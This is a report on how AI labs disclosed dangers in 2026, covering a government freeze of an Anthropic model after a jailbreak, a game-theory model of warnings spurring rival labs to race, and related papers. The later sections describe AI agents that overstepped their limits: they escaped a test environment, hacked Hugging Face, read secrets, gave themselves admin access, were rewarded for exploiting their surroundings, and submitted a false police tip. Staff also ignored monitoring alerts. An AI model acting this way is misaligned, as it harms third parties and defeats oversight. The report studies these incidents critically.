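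The two sides disagreed about almost everything else. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government had asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success, and that the model had to stay locked down until national security agencies strengthened their defences. Lutnick warned in his letter that military intelligence users in China or Russia might get hold of the models, according to Reuters reporter Freifeld. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety.

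Anthropic defended itself in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's researchers had used a jailbreak to get Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the exploit code, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers only what they could already get from other products, and the government's response was disproportionate. Anthropic ran the tests itself, but it named the competing models, so OpenAI or the government could have repeated the tests.

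The restriction also took the models away from defenders. Freifeld (2026) reported that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift it. The European Commission had only recently gained access to the models. In the Financial Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), Helen Toner objected that allied governments were losing access just when they were supposed to be using the models for cyber defence.

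Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method more than 99 per cent of the time but also refused harmless requests from programmers more often. The company also promised officials earlier access to its models and faster reports of serious jailbreaks. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and ended the restriction on 30 June.

### Permission that nobody officially required

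In late June the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). At first, only organisations the government had approved could use the model. After more testing and meetings, OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a source said the government had approved the public release. A White House official denied this, saying that companies needed no permission and took part in tests voluntarily.

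The denial was correct about the law, but a company that had watched Anthropic lose its main product overnight would have been reckless to ignore such a request. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, thought the OpenAI case settled whether Anthropic had been singled out. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that the government was right to want the power to block a dangerous model, but had acted without a formal test or an agreed threshold. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, objected that a president could use such unwritten powers to punish enemies. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that Sacks, who had defended the order against Anthropic, warned after the request to OpenAI that the country was departing from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril".

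### Whether a lab that warns should expect this

Anthropic's warning probably made officials more ready to act, but the immediate cause of the order was Amazon's report. The blogger Manton Reece (2026) thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by spending months telling everyone its model was dangerous, and wrote that the company was now "annoyed that we believed them". But officials might have reacted the same way to a jailbreak of any model they considered this powerful.

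One test of Reece's explanation is to compare Fable 5 with GPT-5.5, whose maker, OpenAI, had been less alarming. GPT-5.5 went on sale in April and nobody ordered OpenAI to withdraw it, even though it could find the same flaws that Amazon reported Fable 5 had found. That fits Reece's explanation, but it also fits two others. First, Fable 5 had a stronger model behind its safeguards, so a worse jailbreak could have released more. Second, the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to expel the company from the Pentagon. A week after the order, though, Trump said that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn't See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026).

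OpenAI also had to delay its next model, GPT-5.6, even though Altman had mocked the Mythos warning. This suggests that staying quiet would not have protected Anthropic for long. The government treated OpenAI more gently, making a request instead of issuing an order, perhaps because OpenAI had been showing officials the model's abilities since before the action against Anthropic. By June the government was paying attention to what models could do, regardless of what their makers said about them.

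A lab that calls its model a danger to national security should therefore expect the government to treat it as one, and to do so at an inconvenient time. Amodei had himself argued, in an essay published days before the letter arrived, that governments should be able to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against arbitrary decisions. Anthropic had warned that some jailbreaks were inevitable, but it made the mistake of releasing Fable 5 before agreeing with officials on which ones would justify withdrawing the model.

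Anthropic proposed a scale for judging jailbreaks only after the shutdown, and was drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it needs, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account of the evidence, the jailbreak Amazon found would have scored low on the first measure. If both sides had accepted such a scale before 9 June, officials could have checked Amazon's report against it before deciding whether to cut off every user.

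## A model of warnings that speed up a rival

Whether or not the Mythos warning made OpenAI hurry, we can use game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, to study when a sensible rival would hurry after hearing a true warning. Ding, of the School of Finance at Renmin University of China, works this out for two labs in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*.

### Two labs and a proven danger

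The first lab tests its AI system and either finds proof of a danger or doesn't. It also knows privately whether its research is advanced, meaning it has reached a technical milestone but a fast-moving competitor could still catch up. The lab can publish a warning or stay silent if it has proof, but must stay silent otherwise, so false warnings are impossible. Defenders respond to a warning by patching their software or tightening access, which works equally well whether or not the lab is advanced.

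The rival can't see whether the first lab is advanced. It can keep to its planned schedule or speed up, and it weighs the lead it might contest against the proven danger of rushing.

The table gives the symbols and the values in Ding's example. Gains and losses are in arbitrary units.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that a lab with proof of a danger is advanced | 0.7 |
| v_H, v_L | Rival's gain from speeding up if the first lab is advanced (H) or not (L) | 10, 0 |
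| c | Rival's ordinary cost of speeding up | 3 |
| h | Rival's extra expected loss from haste once the danger is proven | 3 |
| u | Chance of "advanced" at which the rival breaks even by speeding up | 0.6 |
| b | First lab's gain from warning, including any outside reward | 4 |
| k | First lab's cost of preparing a warning, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12 | varies |
| K_H, K_L | First lab's loss if the rival speeds up, when the lab is advanced (H) or not (L) | 3, 1 |
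| x | Chance that the rival speeds up after a warning | to be found |
| b† | Value of b at which pursuit becomes certain | to be found |

If the rival thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the first lab is advanced, it expects to gain 0.6 × 10 = 6 by speeding up and to lose 3 + 3 = 6, so it breaks even. In general, the break-even probability is u = (c + h − v_L) ÷ (v_H − v_L).

Before any news, the rival would expect to lose 1.4 by speeding up, because only a fifth of tests find a danger and labs that find none are rarely advanced. Suppose the rival then learns of one proven danger, picked at random from all those that labs have found. The chance that the lab that found it is advanced is q, or 70 per cent, so the rival now expects to gain 7 − 6 = 1 by speeding up. The proof makes speeding up more dangerous, but it raises the expected prize by more. Warnings can therefore speed up the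 rival only if q > u.

### Why the more advanced lab stays silent more often

Labs choose which dangers to publish, so the rival doesn't see a random sample. If the rival speeds up, an advanced lab loses K_H = 3 and a less advanced lab loses K_L = 1. A lab warns if its gain from warning, b, is at least as large as the effort of preparing the warning, k, plus its expected loss from the rival speeding up. If the rival speeds up with probability x, an advanced lab warns when k ≤ b − K_H x, and a less advanced lab warns when k ≤ b − K_L x.

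Suppose the rival sped up after every warning. An advanced lab would then warn only if preparation cost less than 4 − 3 = 1, which happens one time in twelve. A less advanced lab would warn if preparation cost less than 3, which happens three times in twelve. Only 44 per cent of the labs issuing warnings would be advanced, so the rival would lose by speeding up.

Suppose instead that the rival never sped up. Both kinds of lab would warn a third of the time, 70 per cent of those issuing warnings would be advanced, and the rival would be missing an opportunity. Neither pattern can last. In the stable outcome the rival speeds up after some warnings, just often enough that the share of advanced labs among those that warn equals its break-even point:

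q(b − K_H x) ÷ [q(b − K_H x) + (1 − q)(b − K_L x)] = u

Solving this for x gives

x = b/b†, where b† = K_H + (1 − q)u(K_H − K_L)/(q − u)

If b exceeds b†, the rival speeds up after every warning, so x can't rise above 1. In the example, b† = 3 + (0.3 × 0.6 × 2)/0.1 = 6.6. With b = 4, the rival speeds up after 4/6.6 of warnings, or about 61 per cent.

Real companies don't set their research schedules at random. But Ding shows in an appendix that much the same pattern appears if rivals differ in how easily they can speed up, perhaps because some have spare computing power, and the first lab doesn't know which kind of rival it faces.

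At this rate of pursuit, advanced labs publish 18 per cent of the dangers they can prove and less advanced labs publish 28 per cent. If preparing a warning costs 3, a less advanced lab publishes it, but an advanced lab with the same proof does not. The labs best placed to find new dangers are therefore the most likely to withhold them.

A rival learns little from silence alone, because about 96 per cent of projects issue no warning and most have nothing to report. The chance that a silent lab is advanced is 20 per cent, compared with 22 per cent before any news. But if the rival learned from a leak that a silent lab had found a danger, that chance would rise to 73 per cent, which is higher than after a public warning and high enough to justify pursuit. Competitors would therefore have good reason to suspect that a lab was advanced if it missed a promised risk report and they also had some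 sign that it had found a danger.

### When warnings make accidents less likely

To work out the effect on safety, Ding assumes that a single accident would hurt everyone. In the example, defenders who act on a warning cut the chance of that accident by 3 percentage points, and a rival that speeds up adds 4. On average, warnings lower the risk if a rival speeds up after fewer than three-quarters of them.

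A lab that warns without any outside reward always meets this condition. It spends resources preparing the warning and may lose ground to the rival, and its only benefit is a lower chance of suffering the accident. It would therefore warn only if it expected defenders to prevent more harm than the rival's haste would cause. Because the accident would harm everyone, the warning makes others safer too.

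This guarantee covers only the warnings that labs choose to give. Without a reward, b in the example is only 0.75, and advanced labs publish about 3 per cent of the dangers they can prove. In a second possible outcome, no lab warns at all, because the rival would take any warning as a sure sign of an advanced lab and chase that lab. Ding considers this outcome fragile, since a less advanced lab has less to lose from being chased and so more reason to warn.

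Rewards bring out more warnings, but they also make each warning more likely to trigger pursuit.

| Outside reward | Total gain from warning (b) | Warnings followed by pursuit | Change in accident risk, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 2.475 | 37.5% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 4 | 61% | −0.024 |
| 4.2 | 4.95 | 75% | 0 |
| 6.25 | 7 | 100% | +0.077 |

The changes are small because few projects both find a danger and publish it. A moderate reward is best here because the lab ignores the harm an accident would do to others, so without a reward it warns too rarely. As the reward grows, it leads more advanced labs to publish warnings, the rival speeds up more often, and the extra haste eventually does more damage than the patching prevents.

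An official who looked only at the published warnings could miss this. As long as b is below 6.6, 60 per cent of the labs that warn are advanced, whatever the reward. The warnings would all be true and come from the same mix of labs as before, but each one would provoke more racing.

### Publicity as a reward

Ding counts publicity as an outside reward, along with subsidies and legal protection for labs that report. The complaint about "fear-based marketing" can then be put more precisely: a lab may publish a warning for the attention even when the race it provokes does more harm than the patches prevent. Proving that the danger is real doesn't answer this complaint, because a warning can be true and useful to defenders and still do more harm than good.

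Nobody has measured how much the publicity from the Mythos warning was worth to Anthropic. The company also gave up sales by restricting the model, which reduced its net gain from the announcement. A lab that warned about a product it was launching the same day would not give up sales in this way.

Publicity may do more harm than a subsidy of the same average size. In Ding's game both kinds of lab receive the same reward, but investors and customers will probably pay more attention to a lab they think is ahead. Suppose warning is worth 6 to an advanced lab and still 4 to a less advanced one. Even if the rival always sped up, both would warn whenever preparation cost less than 3. Advanced labs would again make up 70 per cent of those that warn, the rival would speed up after every warning, and each warning would add a percentage point to the risk of an accident.

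### Adding a confidential channel

Suppose the lab can also report a danger confidentially to some defenders without the rival learning of it. In the example, the confidential report reaches fewer defenders and cuts the accident risk by 2 points instead of 3, but earns the same outside reward of 3.25. The confidential report is worth 3.75 to the lab, while a public warning is worth 4.

An advanced lab gives up 0.25 by reporting confidentially, but avoids a loss of 3 if the rival would have pursued its public warning. If the rival pursued more than 8.3 per cent of public warnings (0.25 ÷ 3), every advanced lab would report confidentially. The rival would then know that public warnings came only from less advanced labs, and would stop pursuing them. If the rival pursued a smaller share, no lab would report confidentially, and pursuit would become worthwhile again. The rival therefore ends up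 pursuing about 8 per cent of public warnings, down from 61 per cent.

About a third of the advanced labs that report do so confidentially, while less advanced labs always report in public. Advanced labs report 31 per cent of the dangers they find, up from 18, and less advanced labs report 33 per cent, up from 28. Accident risk falls by 0.159 percentage points instead of 0.024, more than six times as much. Having both channels also lowers the risk more than the confidential channel alone, which would lower it by 0.125 points.

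These gains depend on rewarding public and confidential reports equally, which publicity can't do. If the whole reward of 3.25 came from public attention, a confidential report would be worth only 0.5 to the lab. An advanced lab would have to give up 3.5 to avoid an expected loss of 1.8, so it would keep warning in public, and pursuit would stay at 61 per cent. A government that wants labs to use real confidential channels may therefore have to replace the publicity with another reward, such as legal protection.

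Compulsory publication would stop labs from withholding dangers, but it would also remove the rival's reason for doubt. In the example, the rival would see every proven danger, know that 70 per cent came from advanced labs, and speed up each time. Accident risk would rise by 0.2 percentage points. Compulsory confidential reports would lower the risk by 0.4 points if they reached as many defenders as the voluntary ones.

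### What other models say about knowing a rival's progress

Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether labs become more careful or more reckless when they can see each other's progress. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses how many precautions to take, each of which slows it down. The fastest team wins, and the fewer precautions it took, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster.

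The table applies their formulas to two teams in two situations. In one, losing the race is as bad as a disaster and differences in capability matter a lot (enmity e = 1, capability range μ = 2). In the other, losing is half as bad and capability matters less than risk-taking (e = 0.5, μ = 0.5).

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, high enmity and large capability range | Chance of disaster, lower enmity and small capability range |
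|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Both teams' capability | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in both columns, because a team that doesn't know where it stands has less reason to gamble. This result is the least useful for policy, since a lab can hardly avoid knowing how good its own models are. Which of the other two rows is safer depends on the situation. Seeing a rival close behind leads a team to cut precautions to stay in front, while seeing that it is far ahead lets it be careful. Armstrong and colleagues found that when losing is as bad as a disaster, the first effect is stronger and teams are safer not knowing each other's progress.

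That result assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) allowed for luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* by adding a number, m, for how decisive a lead is. In their main example, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. At m = 6, a performance lead of 0.1 gives the leader about a 65 per cent chance of winning. When a small lead settles the race, close rivals who know each other's capabilities take desperate risks, but when luck matters more, cutting precautions adds little to a team's chance of winning.

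Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical examples are less convincing than their mathematics. Sputnik was a public success in a close race, and it made the Americans hurry. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race. They also suggest that America might not have rushed to build missiles if Khrushchev had proved his lead rather than just boasted about it. But America's build-up had begun in response to real Soviet successes, so proof of a larger lead could easily have sped it up.

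In commercial AI, Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, customers can switch to a better model that arrives later. A small lead therefore probably doesn't settle the contest, which favours openness in Emery-Xu's model. But labs that expect whoever builds the first very powerful AI to win everything would behave more like the teams in *Racing to the Precipice*.

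Gan goes further and finds that complete openness would slow everyone down. The paper models three labs as they progress from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs race, this takes 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Gan took both figures from a published scenario rather than estimating them. Under a common speed limit chosen to maximise the labs' joint profits, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6 per cent.

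If every lab published its capability research immediately, the labs would slow to that same pace without a speed limit. No lab could get ahead, so none would gain by hurrying. Each lab's research would also advance all the others, so a lab that added to the danger would raise its own risk by the full amount instead of a third of it. Labs would cut capability research from 50 per cent of their computing power to 0.06 per cent. A slowdown of that size is hard to take literally, but the reason for slowing is sound.

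A safety warning shares far less than full publication. In Ding's game, it hints to the rival that a valuable lead exists but leaves the lead in place, so the rival has more reason to race. Full publication would remove the lead, but it would also give criminals hacking methods. Gan leaves out that risk because the catastrophe in that model comes from losing control of AI, not from people misusing it. Gan acknowledges that delays, research kept private and foreign rivals would weaken the effect of publication. *The IAEA Solution* proposes a narrower pact in which the leader shares other technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology.

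Regular information about rivals can also make restraint possible. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can agree to advance no faster than safety research, and each keeps the agreement because the other would otherwise start racing. The threat of a race deters cheating less when firms can hide their progress. If safety research moves at half the firms' top speed and a firm can hide its work for six months, a firm that cheats gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work. Firms can therefore benefit by committing to reveal internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator who works inside the lab.

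*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a paper by the same economists from two months earlier, models firms that can stop for good but learn only after a delay whether their rival has stopped. If the delay is long, both may race until disaster. Shortening it enough helps, but when the firms only partly trust each other, a modest reduction can make matters worse, because each waits to see the other stop first.

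These papers are compatible with Ding's because they concern a different kind of information. A lab issues a warning once, at a time it chooses, and its rival can respond only by changing its own plans. Continuous monitoring lets each lab see whether the other is still holding back. A lab's warnings would cause less racing if its competitors already had a reliable way to check its pace.

### How much depends on the assumptions

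Ding's game has only one rival, but several labs compete at the frontier. If three rivals each made the same calculation independently, and each did the first lab the same damage by speeding up, each would pursue less often, but the expected number of pursuers would still be 0.61, because an advanced lab cares about the total damage. Real rivals also race one another, however. In Gan's calculations, labs put 11 per cent of their computing power into capability research when there are two of them, 50 per cent when there are three and 95 per cent, the most the model allows, when there are four. A warning that leads one rival to speed up could lead the others to do the same.

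The warning in the game also carries no test scores, whereas Anthropic published benchmark results with the Mythos announcement. In the example with b = 4, if scores revealed exactly how advanced a lab was, accident risk would fall by 0.048 percentage points, twice as much as without scores. The rival would chase every advanced lab that warned and ignore the rest, which means it would chase 37 per cent of warnings. Advanced labs would publish only 8 per cent of their proven dangers instead of 18, while less advanced labs would publish 33 per cent instead of 28. The drawback is that the most advanced labs would publish less, and their dangers may matter most. The game does not account for this because it treats every danger as equally serious.

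The result depends more on how the proof changes the rival's own fears. Ding assumes that a proven danger makes haste riskier, which is plausible if the danger is that labs will lose control of their systems, but less so if it is hacking. A rival that learns a competitor's model can break into browsers has some reason to add safeguards before release, but little reason to think its own next training run will cause an accident. If h is 0 in the example, the rival breaks even at 30 per cent instead of 60, b† falls to 3.45, and the rival responds to every warning with pursuit. A competitor that believes in the capability but dismisses the danger would reason the same way.

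The rival must also be able to contest the lead. If the lead were insurmountable, news of it would discourage the rival, and advanced labs would want to announce their progress. Kocourek found in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* that a firm gains by revealing a breakthrough only if its rival hasn't already revealed one and the research is costly. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between states, finds that a laggard with little capability doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Leads in AI have recently looked contestable, as the quick arrival of GPT-5.5 showed. But a rival that has nearly finished a similar model can't finish it much sooner, so a warning may change its plans less than the game implies.

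The model's largest weakness is that nobody has measured any of these quantities, and the answer is very sensitive to some of them. If only the rival's break-even point, u, changes in the example, pursuit follows 89 per cent of warnings when u is 0.5, 9 per cent when it is 0.69, and none when it is 0.7. No one outside a rival lab could tell these cases apart, so the 61 per cent figure illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast for OpenAI or anyone else.

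Better records could narrow the range. Besides rivals' dated schedules, Ding recommends that an oversight body or outside evaluator keep confidential logs of labs' tests, including dangers the labs never published. Those logs would show how often proven dangers come from advanced labs and whether those labs do withhold more of them.

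## OpenAI's Astra notice and the incident reports of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI had less choice about disclosure than labs do in Ding's game, where each lab decides for itself whether anyone hears of a danger. Hugging Face, whose website developers use to store and share AI models, had already announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems, though it did not know which model the agent used. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that the agent ran on its own models, which had escaped from a closed environment where the company was testing how well they could hack. Over the next six weeks, OpenAI paused some of its training, gave an unreleased model called Astra the highest danger rating in its safety framework, and announced that it would soon release Astra to the public.

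### Six weeks of announcements

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI disclosed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | Its models had compromised Hugging Face during a test | Tightened controls on its research systems and helped Hugging Face investigate |
| 28 and 29 July | The models had also got into four accounts on other services | Shut down one of the models and described the work of its outside reviewers |
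| 7 August | It could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" hacking ability | Paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | It had paused some training for two weeks | Kept its largest planned training run on hold |
| 26 August | Its staff had missed warning signs before the break-in | Published a technical report |
| 1 September | Astra did reach "Critical" | Planned a release with limits, having restarted the large training run on 28 August |

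In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) called the break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident" and described its findings as preliminary. It also said that the test involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and a more capable unreleased model, both running without some of the safeguards that normally stop customers from using them to hack. Readers could therefore see that the product they could buy was harder to misuse than the version that had broken into Hugging Face.

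Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). He also used his statement to argue for wide access to AI, which his company promotes, and OpenAI included his praise in its announcement. Still, Hugging Face was the victim of the break-in, and it did not accuse OpenAI of hiding anything.

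### What the first accounts left out

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intruder before its team and OpenAI's made contact, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know about the hack until a week after it happened. OpenAI wrote on 21 July that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally, so a reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI had caught the problem quickly.

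The technical report of 26 August, summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), was much less flattering. A monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test. A month earlier, another team had seen agents using the internet without permission. OpenAI conceded that some of these signs could have led it to respond earlier. It also found that its training might have encouraged the behaviour, because models had sometimes received rewards after exploiting weaknesses in their surroundings.

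The report also showed that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and read 956 passwords and other secrets belonging to OpenAI itself. Like Anthropic's admissions in April, these disclosures are easier to believe because they are embarrassing.

One reassurance in the August notice was true but too narrow. OpenAI wrote that Astra "was not involved in exploiting Hugging Face". The technical report, published 19 days later, revealed that on 19 July another internal model from Astra's family had given itself administrator access inside OpenAI, in a separate test. A reader of the first statement would probably have assumed that the summer's incidents had nothing to do with models like Astra. British ministers similarly misled people about beef by giving an assurance without the information people needed to interpret it. OpenAI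 may not have finished tracing that model's actions by 7 August, in which case it should have written that it was still checking other models in Astra's family.

### From "cannot rule out" to "Critical"

OpenAI published the Astra notice, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the day after it reached its conclusion. The notice used the term "Critical", which OpenAI's safety framework had already defined. For hacking, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a goal. By contrast, TEPCO avoided the word "meltdown" for two months, even though it also had a written definition.

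The notice contained no test results, however. OpenAI wrote that Astra had performed too strongly for the company to rule out the rating, but outsiders could not tell how close the model had come to the threshold. Defenders could prepare for stronger attacks in general, but they had nothing specific to fix.

The evidence came 25 days later in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored perfectly on a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because those flaws might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. When experts tested Astra against a well-protected browser, it escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. Anthropic's best-known Firefox result for Claude Mythos Preview had left the sandbox out, so Astra's result showed the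 danger to an ordinary user more directly.

OpenAI therefore confirmed the alarming rating and announced the coming release in the same post. It could do both because the rating describes what Astra can do, while the decision to release it depends on the safeguards. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards would still have to catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve.

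OpenAI also built a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, in which a model could cheat by attacking the systems around it. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but some models can tell a test from real use, and Astra's developers knew which failure they had to prevent. OpenAI had not said in its August notice what result Astra must reach, just as Anthropic had not for its own model before its June release.

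### Rivals checked their own tests

The clearest response from a competitor came from Anthropic, which read OpenAI's disclosure and began reviewing its own hacking tests for similar cases. Nine days later, on 30 July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, and urged other labs to do similar reviews. Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing.

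Anthropic named OpenAI's announcement as the reason for its review, which is good evidence that the disclosure prompted useful work. A rival could also have sped up without telling anyone, because OpenAI had revealed that it had an unreleased model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. But an incident report gives competitors something to do besides racing. Any lab that runs hacking tests can check whether its own have gone wrong, even if it has no model as capable as OpenAI's best.

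By 24 July, AI executives were demanding more details from OpenAI, Forlini reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). A Republican and a Democrat in the House requested a briefing and asked why nobody had identified the activity sooner, according to the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats. Within days of the disclosure, another bipartisan pair proposed a bill that would create a Commerce Department post to oversee AI security and have the department accredit auditors, according to a news report on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu, one of the bill's sponsors.

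OpenAI still faced scrutiny after it became more open. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena the week the technical report came out. Representative Greg Casar had asked OpenAI for logs of the incidents, and after the company replied on 31 August, he called its response "insufficient" because it had not released them. His letter, published by his office, listed OpenAI's security errors using the company's own reply. Publishing the complete logs might help attackers, but OpenAI could show the logs to investigators in confidence.

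The Hugging Face case is a poor reason for other labs to disclose less, though a lawyer advising one might draw that conclusion. The victim had already gone public, so if OpenAI had stayed silent, it would have been waiting for somebody else to name it. Disclosure is harder to secure when the victim hasn't noticed anything. The Philadelphia police, for example, hadn't noticed anything wrong when an Anthropic model sent them a false tip.

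### A false tip about a murder

Anthropic's first search for incidents was quick but incomplete. It covered about 141,000 test records and found the three cases that the company reported in July. While gathering material for METR in August, Anthropic noticed that it had missed some records, which contained a fourth case from January. It then searched about 481 million records, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed both the fourth case and why the first search had missed it.

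Publishing the incomplete result in July was still the better choice. A search as large as the later one would have delayed the news, and Anthropic had told readers that its account might change. It also announced the correction in a prominent report of its own, unlike the Nuclear Regulatory Commission after its hydrogen mistake.

On 9 October Anthropic published a broader report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It describes cases in which Claude ran commands on a server with a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data behind a fee or access restriction, or got around the limits on a tool for reading web pages. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency, but did not name the organisations, partly because they had asked it not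 to. It judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

One of these cases became national news. On 18 July Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a killing, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

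Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the event and two days before it published its report. The police called the delay "unacceptable" and reminded technology companies that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators". Landymore's (2026) article, *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, emphasised the police's anger more than the tip's lack of effect.

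In Sandman's terms, the hazard was tiny and the outrage was reasonable. No detective wasted time on the tip, so "minimal" fairly described the practical harm. But Anthropic had let a machine send the police false information about a murder and had taken nearly twelve weeks to tell them. It would have done better to apologise for the delay as well as assess the impact, and to explain how much of the delay came before its staff found the tip and how much after. That matters because slow detection calls for better monitoring, whereas if staff knew and waited, the company needs a rule about how soon to tell the people affected.

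Hugging Face sounded much less angry than the police, although it suffered far more harm. It heard from OpenAI within days of announcing the break-in and got help with its defences, while the police had no say in the experiment and nothing to gain from it. Hugging Face also does business with AI companies, so a hospital or a bank might react differently.

### When staff sound more worried than the company

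Some of the year's warnings came outside the labs' official announcements. Jacob Coxon published his warning in a resignation post in September. In November, a Raw Story headline about unreleased models described employees at AI companies as secretly terrified.

By 10 September, public warnings about AI's dangers from several Anthropic and OpenAI researchers had already added to concern in Congress. Axios reported that day that a Senate subcommittee was investigating how OpenAI had handled the Hugging Face break-in. Senator Josh Hawley wrote to Sam Altman that more experts were warning about existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and mentioned three Anthropic researchers who had spoken out that week.

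OpenAI could fully explain the break-in without addressing the researchers' fears about whether future AI will be safe. But people who hear employees describe a much larger danger than the company does will be more suspicious of its next technical report. Outsiders can't easily tell a lab whose employees simply disagree from one that is suppressing bad news, as TEPCO did when its president ordered staff not to use the word "meltdown".

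Someone who resigns over a danger is usually sincere, because they are giving up a well-paid job. They may also have seen models that the public hasn't. But sincerity doesn't make a forecast correct, and reporters are more likely to quote a frightened employee than a calm one. In a lab of 5,000 people, ten alarmed employees could fill a long article but would make up only 0.2 per cent of the staff. Anonymous warnings are even harder to judge, because readers can't ask what the person worked on or observed.

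Employees who speak publicly also can't always describe the evidence without breaking a confidence. Their readers may learn that a well-informed person is frightened, but not why or what anyone should do about it. Such a warning can still lead people to press politicians for action, but if that isn't its purpose, it comes close to causing undue alarm.

Labs could reduce the gap by publishing internal disagreement before an employee feels obliged to reveal it. The American intelligence estimate of September 1961, for example, recorded the Air Force's dissent about Soviet missiles. A system card could similarly report how many of the staff who assessed a model disagreed with its rating, and why. Readers would then know whether few or many of them shared a worried employee's view.

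### What a pause can prove

People often judge a warning by what the speaker gives up. A pause makes a lab's warning more believable if the lab would be unlikely to pause without believing it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described OpenAI's decision as possibly the first time a leading lab had committed to slowing one of its own models because of hacking concerns. In February, Anthropic had withdrawn its own promise to pause.

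The two-week pause followed the break-in, and OpenAI needed to repair its own systems, so the pause was strong evidence of a security problem but weak evidence of what OpenAI believed about Astra. Suppose a reader starts by thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that OpenAI's leaders are worried about their new models. If worried leaders would pause 80 per cent of the time and unworried ones 20 per cent, a pause raises that chance to 80 per cent. If the need for repairs would make unworried leaders pause 70 per cent of the time, the chance rises only to 53 per cent.

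The measures that went beyond repairs are more persuasive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's largest planned training run remained on hold while it tested smaller runs for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitored. The company described the "great cost and delays" of its security work but gave no total, so outsiders could not compare what it gave up with the publicity it gained.

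Outsiders also had no direct way to check the pause. OpenAI announced it on 18 August, after the two weeks were over, although its staff had told a security conference earlier that month that they were slowing research down. Announcing a pause in advance would be more convincing, because people could watch for signs that the lab was breaking its word, but it would also tell rivals when they had a chance to catch up. An outside evaluator could avoid that problem by checking the lab's computing records during the pause and confirming the dates afterwards.

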